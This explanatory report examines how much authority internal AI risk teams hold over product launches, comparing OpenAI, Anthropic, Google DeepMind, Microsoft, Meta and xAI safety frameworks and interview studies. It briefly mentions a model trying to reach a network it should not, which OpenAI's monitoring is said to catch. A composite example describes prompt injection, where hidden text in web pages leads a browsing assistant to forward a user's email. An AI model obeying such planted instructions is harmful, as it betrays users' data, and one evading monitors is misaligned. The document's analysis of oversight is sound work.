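# Whether internal AI risk teams have the authority to change products

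## What is an internal AI risk team, and what counts as authority over a product?

An internal AI risk team is any group within an AI company, whatever its title, whose job is to find out how the company's systems could cause harm and to reduce that harm. Some of these teams test chatbots for abusive output, some study whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and some write rules that other employees have to follow. Most of them do not build the product. The managers and engineers who do, and who are responsible for its schedule and success, make up the product team.

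When a risk team finds a problem, it usually proposes a mitigation, which is a change to the model, the product or the release plan that should reduce the risk. Someone then has to decide whether to make that change, and someone has to make the release decision, which is whether to launch, delay, restrict or cancel. The risk team's say in these decisions differs between companies, and often from one launch to the next.

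Responsible AI is a young occupation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns, the earliest from 2019. In the early studies, individual advocates mostly improvised the work. From about 2023, researchers more often found dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist or responsible-AI engineer. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments, so there are many more accounts of how much power these people feel they have than direct observations of what they got changed.

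### The kinds of team

Responsible AI teams deal with fairness, privacy, transparency and misuse across a company's products. They write standards, review planned uses and give advice. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI guides policy, and its Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team gives what the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls hands-on counselling on higher-risk uses, for example in healthcare. Such teams are usually "horizontal", meaning they serve many products, while "vertical" teams each build one. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study at a large software company, uses these terms. Its 25 participants encountered company-wide rules mainly at product launches and compliance reviews.

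Trust and safety teams developed at social media companies. They write the rules on what users may do with a product and enforce them, for example by blocking accounts or adjusting filters.

Red teams attack their own company's systems before outsiders do. They report which attacks worked and how to repeat them. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 such operations in 2024, according to the trade outlet DIGIT.

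The companies that train the most capable models have frontier-safety or preparedness groups. These groups test models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and advise on safeguards. They normally work under a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team under a December 2023 framework. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says it still exists.

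Model risk teams come from banking, where they check the mathematical models that colleagues use to price loans or detect fraud. They write validation reports, which often include limits on how staff may use the model.

Internal auditors work less directly with the technology than red teams do. They evaluate whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that "internal audit" has this specific meaning in corporate governance, though people often use the phrase for any check a company runs on itself. Internal auditors would ask whether the red team's findings reach anyone who can act on them, and would leave the attacks to the red team.

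### One feature, from idea to launch

Browse with Copilot is a feature that browses the web for its user, opening pages and filling in forms. Microsoft describes how its staff mapped the risks, red-teamed realistic attacks, added layers of mitigation and first launched the feature as a preview with user controls. Who holds which power during this process differs by company. The following example of a similar assistant is a composite of the usual pattern, not an account of Microsoft.

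A product manager is a mid-level manager who decides what a product should do and in what order the team builds it. The product manager proposes the feature and agrees a launch date with a director. The engineers are in the same product group and take their tasks from the product manager's ranked list. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar summary of earlier research, in which product managers control priorities, allocate resources and determine whether ethical considerations get built in at all.

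Data is a partial exception. The assistant needs access to browsing sessions and perhaps saved passwords, and privacy or legal staff often have a say over that access. One product manager told Smith and colleagues about an internal tool that tracks every data request. Once a request is approved, its number is added to the product's record, where security or compliance staff can look it up.

The obvious danger for the risk team to test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page and the model treats it as an instruction, such as to forward the user's email. The red team builds hostile pages and counts how often the assistant follows the hidden instructions. Someone else sets the schedule, which limits how many pages the team can try. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported working within timelines and budgets set by model developers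 or product teams, and some said that this left room only for surface-level evaluation.

The findings go back to the product team as entries on the ranked list, next to ordinary bugs and customer requests. Engineers add a filter and a step that requires the user to confirm before anything is sent. Security, legal and risk staff then record their approval or objections in a launch review. The product manager or the director may give final approval for a small feature, but a senior executive gives it for a flagship product.

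Most of the 25 product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set higher up, rather than as the gatekeepers that engineers and ethicists in earlier studies took them to be. They looked to senior management for ethical decisions, and some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the ethical issues. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one of them said. These are self-descriptions, and people may understate their own responsibility. Still, if engineers rely on the product manager, and the product manager relies on senior management and specialist teams, a product can launch without anyone having consciously accepted its risks.

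### Measuring a problem and fixing it

Suppose the red team tries 200 hostile pages and the assistant obeys 30 of them, or 15% (the numbers are invented). The team needs skill, time and access to the product to measure this. Lowering the rate requires retraining the model, changing the code around it, or removing the assistant's ability to send email. Each of these changes takes weeks of engineering or makes the product less useful, and may also delay the launch. A risk team can have complete freedom to measure without having any say over these changes.

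Microsoft has released RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, IT Brief UK reports. Running such a test every night makes a problem harder to forget, but a failed test blocks a release only if someone with authority over releases has made passing it a requirement.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build that link. A company first states a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one on a "key risk indicator" (a measurable sign of danger) and one on a "key control indicator" (a measurable sign that the mitigations work). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For the browsing assistant, the rule might be that once it can act inside a user's logged-in accounts, its defences must stop at least 99%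 of hostile pages. A red team can supply both measurements, but the power lies with whoever sets the thresholds and can enforce them.

Suppose the engineers' filter cuts the failures from 30 pages to 6, or 3% of the total. The risk that remains after mitigations is called the residual risk, and someone must accept it before release. That person is the risk owner, a named individual who answers for the risk and decides whether to accept it. Under the hypothetical 99% rule, the feature could not ship. Without a rule, the risk owner decides, and in many companies that would be the product director, whose own launch depends on the decision.

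### A ladder of powers

The powers that a risk team may hold over a product run roughly from weak to strong.

1. To be informed. The team learns what is about to launch and what the known risks are. Internal auditors hold a strong version of this. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their professional body, holds that they need unfettered access to people, resources and data, and the IIA also wants them to stay out of management's decisions.
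2. To be consulted. The decision-maker has to hear the team first and may then disagree. This is an advisory role. At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for the riskiest models, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company's leadership can approve or reject what it recommends.
3. To set requirements. The team writes rules that apply before any particular product comes up. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines a list of "restricted uses" and updates it, as the company describes in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.
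4. To delay. In the same document Microsoft says that models it rates as high or critical risk go through further review and mitigation before deployment. If the reviewers can take the time they need, they can move the date.
5. To veto. The holder can stop a release until they agree or a named superior overrules them. At many banks, staff may not use a new credit model until the model risk team has approved it, unless a senior committee grants an exception.
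6. To change the product oneself. A trust and safety team that runs the filter in front of a chatbot can tighten it the same afternoon, without asking the product team.

The order is approximate. The power to delay a launch by two weeks matters little in a quiet month, but it is close to a veto when the chief executive has already announced the date. A written requirement can achieve more than a veto because it applies to every launch and nobody has to start a dispute to invoke it. A team that controls a filter may have no say over whether the model behind it ships.

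A company's public commitment to pause a product also does not by itself give any particular team the right to call the pause. Microsoft, for example, says in its OECD submission that the company will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

### Who has the right, and who has the power

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question inside an organisation, such as a product manager's control over the order of tasks. Most decision rights in a company are delegated, meaning that a superior has granted them and can take them back or overrule their use. A risk team's veto is normally delegated too, by the chief executive or the board. An override is a superior's decision to proceed against a risk team's recommendation or veto. OpenAI's rules, for example, allow its leadership to override its advisory group's advice.

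Companies often leave these decision rights vague. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, written with Boston Consulting Group after a poll of 12 experts, advises firms to specify what a central responsible-AI team can decide. Otherwise, the team will have "the responsibility but none of the authority" it needs. This is a consultants' recommendation rather than a research finding.

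The economic theory of delegation distinguishes formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in rules or an organisation chart. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the formal right. For example, a safety lead has real authority if the executive with the formal right to decide signs whatever the lead recommends.

Many companies, especially banks, divide their risk work using the three lines model. The first line delivers products and services. The second consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first, and the third is internal audit, which checks both and answers to the board. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) kept this core structure when it reissued the model in July 2026. Most AI risk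 teams belong in the second line, but the lines describe roles, not departments, so a safety engineer who builds a product's filter is doing first-line work. Responsibility for managing risk stays with the first line. The IIA's 2020 text describes the second line as "never fully independent from management", even where its head has a reporting line to the board. A reporting line is the chain of superiors who set a team's tasks, budget and pay. The 2020 text lists monitoring, advice, guidance, testing, analysis and reporting among second-line tasks but doesn't mention a veto, so a company that wants its risk team to be able to stop a launch has to add that power itself.

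### Two test cases

Suppose a company's rules forbid the release of any model without the signature of its head of safety, who has signed off on all forty models released in the past three years. The head of safety has formal authority, but the signatures alone don't show how much real authority comes with it. Product teams may repair serious faults early because they know the signature could be withheld, in which case the veto works without being used. Or the previous head of safety may have held up a launch and lost half the team's budget, and the successor signs to avoid the same outcome. To distinguish these cases, one would have to look at what happened before each signature, and whether plans changed or dates slipped after the team objected.

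At a second company, the risk team has only an advisory role, but the chief executive has followed every recommendation it has made. This team has much less formal authority than the one with the veto. If the company gave up a quarter's revenue or missed a public launch date to follow some of its advice, the team had real authority over those releases. If it only asked for changes that engineers could make quickly or that the product team already wanted, its record is weak evidence of authority. Its influence also depends on the chief executive, and a new one could stop listening without changing any rules.

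## Who makes the release decision at the leading AI companies?

Senior executives make the release decision, while the teams that run the tests mostly advise. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. Under Microsoft's rules, the executives responsible for AI governance decide, and under Meta's, a "leadership team" does. Anthropic is a partial exception, because a risk officer there has shared the decision with the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve some releases.

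The companies set out these rules in their safety frameworks, which deal only with the largest dangers. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A chatbot that encourages one user's eating disorder and a hiring tool that marks down women both fall far below that threshold. OpenAI addresses such harms through other policies, not the procedure described below. A responsible AI team that wants to hold back a product because of such harms has to rely on ordinary launch reviews.

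### OpenAI: two reports and a recommendation

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, sets out OpenAI's decision rules. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented way to cause severe harm. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

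A release then goes through five steps.

1. OpenAI settles whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model meant for outside users, major new agents (including those that only employees use) and significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) rules on doubtful cases.
2. Staff test the model and compile a Capabilities Report. They use automated tests, and OpenAI fixes in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The SAG then concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the question needs a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study.
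3. Staff compile a Safeguards Report on the protections the model needs. It lists the ways in which this release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The SAG makes one of three findings. It can be confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment. It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or a different form of release.
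5. OpenAI's leadership decides.

"Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. As the risk owner, that person accepts any residual risk and makes the go or no-go decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes the group's final decision when one is needed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the members as internal safety leaders, so the SAG is part of management rather than an outside panel.

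Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by never finishing its debate. If the group asks for three more weeks of tests a few days before a launch, leadership can grant the request or approve the release anyway.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because someone has to weigh a safeguard's drawbacks against the risk, and a committee that could stall any launch by requesting another study would have a veto that nobody meant to give it. But the arrangement also makes the SAG dependent on the person it advises. A member who often recommends against launches can lose the seat after a year without anyone having to dismiss them. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk, which is sensible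 for fixing a weak filter but harder to apply when the risk comes from the model itself.

The SAG itself approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides which borderline releases the framework covers. These powers have some force because OpenAI requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. If the group finds that a model is at the High level and that its safeguards are too weak, leadership has to dispute those findings or break the company's own rule to deploy it, however important it considers the launch.

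A disagreement between OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would leave an internal record, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't expressly promise to disclose that leadership overrode the SAG.

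Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, as it does on releases. The SAG first reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation.

### The committee above OpenAI's management

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board's power matters most before a launch, because although OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

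Four directors led the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman therefore helped oversee safety decisions at the company he ran, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also announced then that the committee, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI listed oversight of major model releases among the committee's tasks (OpenAI, 2025).

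The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position in October 2025. OpenAI was then turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The two officials had a say because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based. They secured terms that keep the committee under the Foundation's board and its chair off the business's board. The terms also let the committee require mitigations, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

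That last term matters because a company's thresholds normally limit what its safety staff can insist on, and anyone who objects to a release below the threshold is only offering an opinion. The committee can go further. It is also the only body outside management that OpenAI's rules allow to stop a release. Its weakness is that it depends on leadership for much of its information, and few ordinary product changes are likely to reach it.

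### Version 2 and the release of Astra

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that safeguards cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that a rewrite was under way. The August post announces no change to who makes the release decision. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so version 2 is still the text to go by.

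The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework before it had a Critical model, and expected to update the framework before it got one. For Critical capabilities, version 2's guideline was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an unreleased model called Astra. It paused some internal work on the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

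*Path to Astra* describes the protections OpenAI thought a Critical model needed against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and after release. One can read this as the specification that version 2 called for. But OpenAI wrote the specification, judged that Astra met it and approved the release, all within four weeks. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but the rule to halt depended on OpenAI's own judgement of when it had specified enough.

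OpenAI's three pre-launch posts about Astra use "we" throughout. They don't name the person who approved the release or mention a recommendation from the SAG or a review by the Safety and Security Committee. A reader can infer from version 2 that Altman or a delegate made the decision, but can't tell whether the SAG agreed, asked for more time or lost an argument. A written decision rule identifies who must answer for a release and whom that person should have consulted, which is useful when something goes wrong, but learning how much the advice counted requires a record of the discussion.

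### A right to stop research

In the same months, OpenAI gave some of its staff a stronger right than the SAG has, but over research rather than products. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, such as a model trying to reach a network it shouldn't. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

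A flagged research job stops unless staff can clear it, whereas leadership can go ahead with a release while the SAG is still in doubt. Presumably the company is readier to grant this right because pausing one job does it little harm compared with missing a launch. The safety team shares the right with researchers, who receive the same alert. OpenAI describes the arrangement as its "current implementation", which it can change.

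The Astra system card also mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model has to go through before employees can use it. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.) Such a test works like the written requirements that some risk teams set, and how strict it is depends on who sets the pass mark.

### Who does the assessing at OpenAI

The SAG works from reports that other people write, and OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists. The newspaper said the team's work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI told Constantin that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts describe specialists who each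 cover one subject. If that is right, the SAG and the head of safety matter more than before, because they are the ones who see all the results together.

OpenAI also wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The framework states that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently reduce the risk. It refers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides, but adds the board of OpenAI Ireland as an overseer for the purposes of European rules. The SAG, the heads of safety and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

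### Anthropic: a risk officer who shares the decision

Anthropic has put a risk officer closer to the decision. An earlier version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how it carries out the policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, staff wrote up a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer together made the final decision. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

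If "together" means that both had to agree, the officer held a veto, which is considerably more authority than the SAG has at OpenAI. How independently the officer can use it depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. A co-founder can contradict a chief executive more safely than a specialist several levels down, but also has a large personal interest in the company's success.

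Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what the people in charge of releases have to decide. Earlier versions tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet the requirements, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and it relies on published Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review.

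According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, each of Anthropic's risk reports assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what already exists. Each report also gives the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic could therefore publish a finding that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still proceed because its own contribution is small. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on such an argument.

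The revision removed a rule that an employee could cite to say the company had to stop if the safeguards were not ready, so the employee now has to convince the company that the risk is too high. But it strengthened oversight of the most contestable argument about risk, that "others are doing it anyway". Two bodies above management now have to agree with that argument, and the members of one don't profit from the release.

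OpenAI allows itself a similar argument, with a weaker check on who can make it. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, version 2 lets OpenAI lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are meaningful, and the public acknowledgment is valuable, but the change requires no special approval, so the decision would stay with the chief executive or a delegate.

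Anthropic (2026) says that risk governance in a fast-moving field should be "iterative", and the company has continued to revise its policy. Version 3.4, in force by 8 July 2026, keeps the same main parts, including the Risk Reports, their external review and a section on governance.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four developers have published shorter rules on these points. The versions described here date from 2025, and the companies can revise them at any time.

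Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model came close to a dangerous capability, the company drew up a response plan and sent it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Before making the model generally available, the company also needed one of these bodies to find its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A council that can approve or refuse is stronger on paper than OpenAI's SAG, which can only recommend. But the framework doesn't specify which council must agree, and outsiders can't easily tell who sits on it or who could overrule it.

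Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 was more definite about who decides. Staff assessed the model before and after mitigation and wrote a recommendation, which had to argue that the remaining risk was low or medium and that the benefits outweighed it. The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision. The decision therefore belonged to people whose job includes governance, whereas OpenAI gives it to the person who runs the whole business. This difference would mean little if the delegate came from the product group.

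Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, product teams had a formal part in assessing the risk of their own products. They reviewed the residual risk with research teams and, where needed, reviewers from several disciplines. A leadership team could then ask for more testing, require more mitigations or approve the release. OpenAI's SAG has similar options but, unlike Meta's leadership team, does not have the power to decide.

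xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on risk owners in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. These are people with responsibility for mitigating particular risks. Naming them is useful, because a known risk then can't fall between two teams. It doesn't settle whether a risk owner who is unhappy with a model can hold it back.

| Company and version | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints the assessors |
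|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Staff write the reports; the SAG judges them | The SAG | Chief executive or delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Chief executive or delegate appoints the SAG |
| Anthropic, 2025 versions, with the 2026 change noted | Staff, with outside review of some reports since 2026 | Staff, through their reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Since 2026, the board and the Trust must approve marginal-risk arguments | Unclear |
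| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff | Staff, through a response plan or safety case | An "appropriate" internal council | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff | Staff, in a written recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | The same reviewers | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
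| xAI (August 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; risk owners handle particular risks | Unclear | Unclear |

A board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive under ordinary company law, so it may be able to stop a release even if the company's safety framework doesn't mention this power. "Unclear" in the fifth column means that the company has not publicly tied the power to safety findings, so nobody in particular has the duty to use it.

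Of the companies compared, OpenAI has the most explicit rules, and they give its risk advisers little formal power. Critics can point to the "filibuster" clause because OpenAI published it. A company with vaguer rules may give its risk staff either less power than OpenAI does or more.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

A broader comparison from December 2025 suggests that vagueness is typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

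The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field with so little practical experience.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

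All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A risk team can show that a release would exceed the company's tolerance if that tolerance is stated in measurable terms. But if the company has only promised to keep risk "acceptable", the person who makes the release decision also decides then what counts as acceptable.

Companies fell furthest behind one another's best practice in governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median score was 20%. For risk analysis, it would score 39%, against a median of 17%. They suggest this is partly because companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. That seems right, since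 a company needs no scientific advance to write down who can stop a launch. Where there is no such rule, the more likely reasons are that nobody has got round to writing one or that management prefers not to be bound by one.

Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that companies may not do what they have written. A company that ignores its well-drafted framework could therefore outscore one that has a thin framework but whose executives listen to their risk staff. Two of the scorers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped to write the risk management framework from which the criteria derive. Other experts might give less weight to a named risk officer or more to an independent board committee.

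The ranking is also dated. Stelling and colleagues noted that some companies had already weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification. They added that when a company doesn't publish its reasons for a change, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. Since then, OpenAI has added its legal framework and started to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's leading score was for a policy it replaced about two months later.

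## Why do product teams often leave a risk team's findings unfixed?

When a risk team finds a problem too small for a safety framework to cover, such as a hiring tool that scores women lower, it usually has to ask the product team for a fix. Managers judge the product team by features, dates and usage, and a fix can set back all three. Unless someone more senior insists on the fix, the product team can acknowledge the finding and leave the problem in place.

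### The interviews and their limits

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from three interview studies. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when responsible AI was barely established as a job. Fourteen of the 26 worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official roles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues drew on 25 interviews and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Many of the more than 150 people they approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their employers' lawyers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. Eighteen of them came from five companies with at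 least 80,000 employees each.

All of these interviews predate OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, so they describe the industry at an earlier stage. The researchers also heard mostly the side of people who work on ethics. Only four of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. A product manager might describe the same refusals as sensible answers to weak requests.

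None of the three studies counted how many findings product teams fixed. The closest figure comes from a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite. In it, 80% of algorithm auditors reported making recommendations that went unimplemented. This shows that the experience is common, but it doesn't give the share of findings that companies ignore, because the 80% would include an auditor with one unimplemented recommendation out of fifty as well as an auditor who never persuaded anyone.

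### Product managers control the time and the engineers

The disputes that Ali and colleagues heard about were often over modest requests, such as money to relabel a dataset or staff time for a fairness evaluation, which checks whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. If the company had not budgeted for this work, the ethics staff sometimes asked product teams to pay for it from their own project budgets.

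Product teams were more often politely slow to act than openly hostile. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, found them agreeable, but they would say that they had no time and had to launch. Appealing to someone above the product manager didn't necessarily help. A former engineer called Morgan said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team against a colleague's launch, because people at the top had no incentive to do so.

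A risk team with its own engineers is less dependent on product teams because it can write a fix itself, but the product's owners still have to accept it. One person in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team that had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on.

Risk teams and product teams also plan over different periods. Product teams in the same study set goals two weeks to three months ahead. Collecting a better dataset can take longer, so a product team can put other work first in every planning round unless it has adopted the dataset work as one of its own goals.

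### Reviewers often arrive shortly before launch

Several ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, early enough for their suggestions to shape the product. But product teams often came to them only after training the model, shortly before deploying it. Gabriel, who worked at a large technology company, thought early contact would prevent most of the anger about delays, and wondered why teams still came so late. One likely reason is that most of the companies did not require an early review, so a product manager could save time by skipping it and risk only a problem that may never come up.

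Late review also affects what reviewers ask for. One engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had learned to focus on fixes that a team could apply at the end, rather than spend much time recommending better ones such as new data. Quick fixes can cause problems too, as when one company added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products and broke other systems at the company.

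Red-teaming also comes late, at least in the Chinese organisations that Ren, Cheon and Li studied in *Organization Matters* (2025). They interviewed 17 people who tested generative AI, managed such testing or researched it. Eleven described red-teaming that started after engineers had built the software, and four described red-teaming just before public release. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, a boss hinted that they should let the defending "blue team" win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Five of the 17 were university researchers and more than half had under a year's experience, so the numbers are a poor guide to Chinese industry as a whole. But the boss's reasoning would make sense anywhere, because fixing a serious flaw at that stage means rebuilding something that managers already regard as finished.

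### Averted harm is hard to count

Many technology companies use a "North Star" metric, a single number such as monthly users that every team is expected to help raise. Quarterly goals and promotions are based on it, so an engineer who spends a month reducing harm has no measured result to show at the end of the quarter. An ethics worker called Dave told Ali and colleagues about early advice that everything would change if the chief executive adopted a single North Star metric for ethics or fairness.

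James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team studied whether the company should add friction to its products to make them more responsible. To win the argument for friction, the team needed firm evidence that the company would lose more money without it than with it. James never saw such evidence. The company's data systems were not set up to produce it, and producing it would have required predicting the future.

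A product team can forecast how much a feature will add to its main goal by the end of the quarter. The risk team is usually warning about something that may not happen, and that won't happen if the fix works. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest challenges. Some translated their work into clicks or lost customers, but these measures suited it badly. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards, which is reasonable but helps only if the product manager believes the problem will come to light.

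Some product teams resisted because they mistakenly feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave often met teams who expected this, but Dave hadn't seen it happen in practice. Engineers also had a fair complaint, because it is hard to plan work without a defined target. When ethics staff introduced them to tools that measure fairness, they asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

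### Access and persuasion depend on goodwill

A risk team needs access to a system to test it. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had not provided an interface that behaved like the version users would get, so the only effective way to audit the product was to write scripts that scraped its output, as an outsider might. Documentation was also often poor, and sometimes the people who built a model had left and nobody fully understood it.

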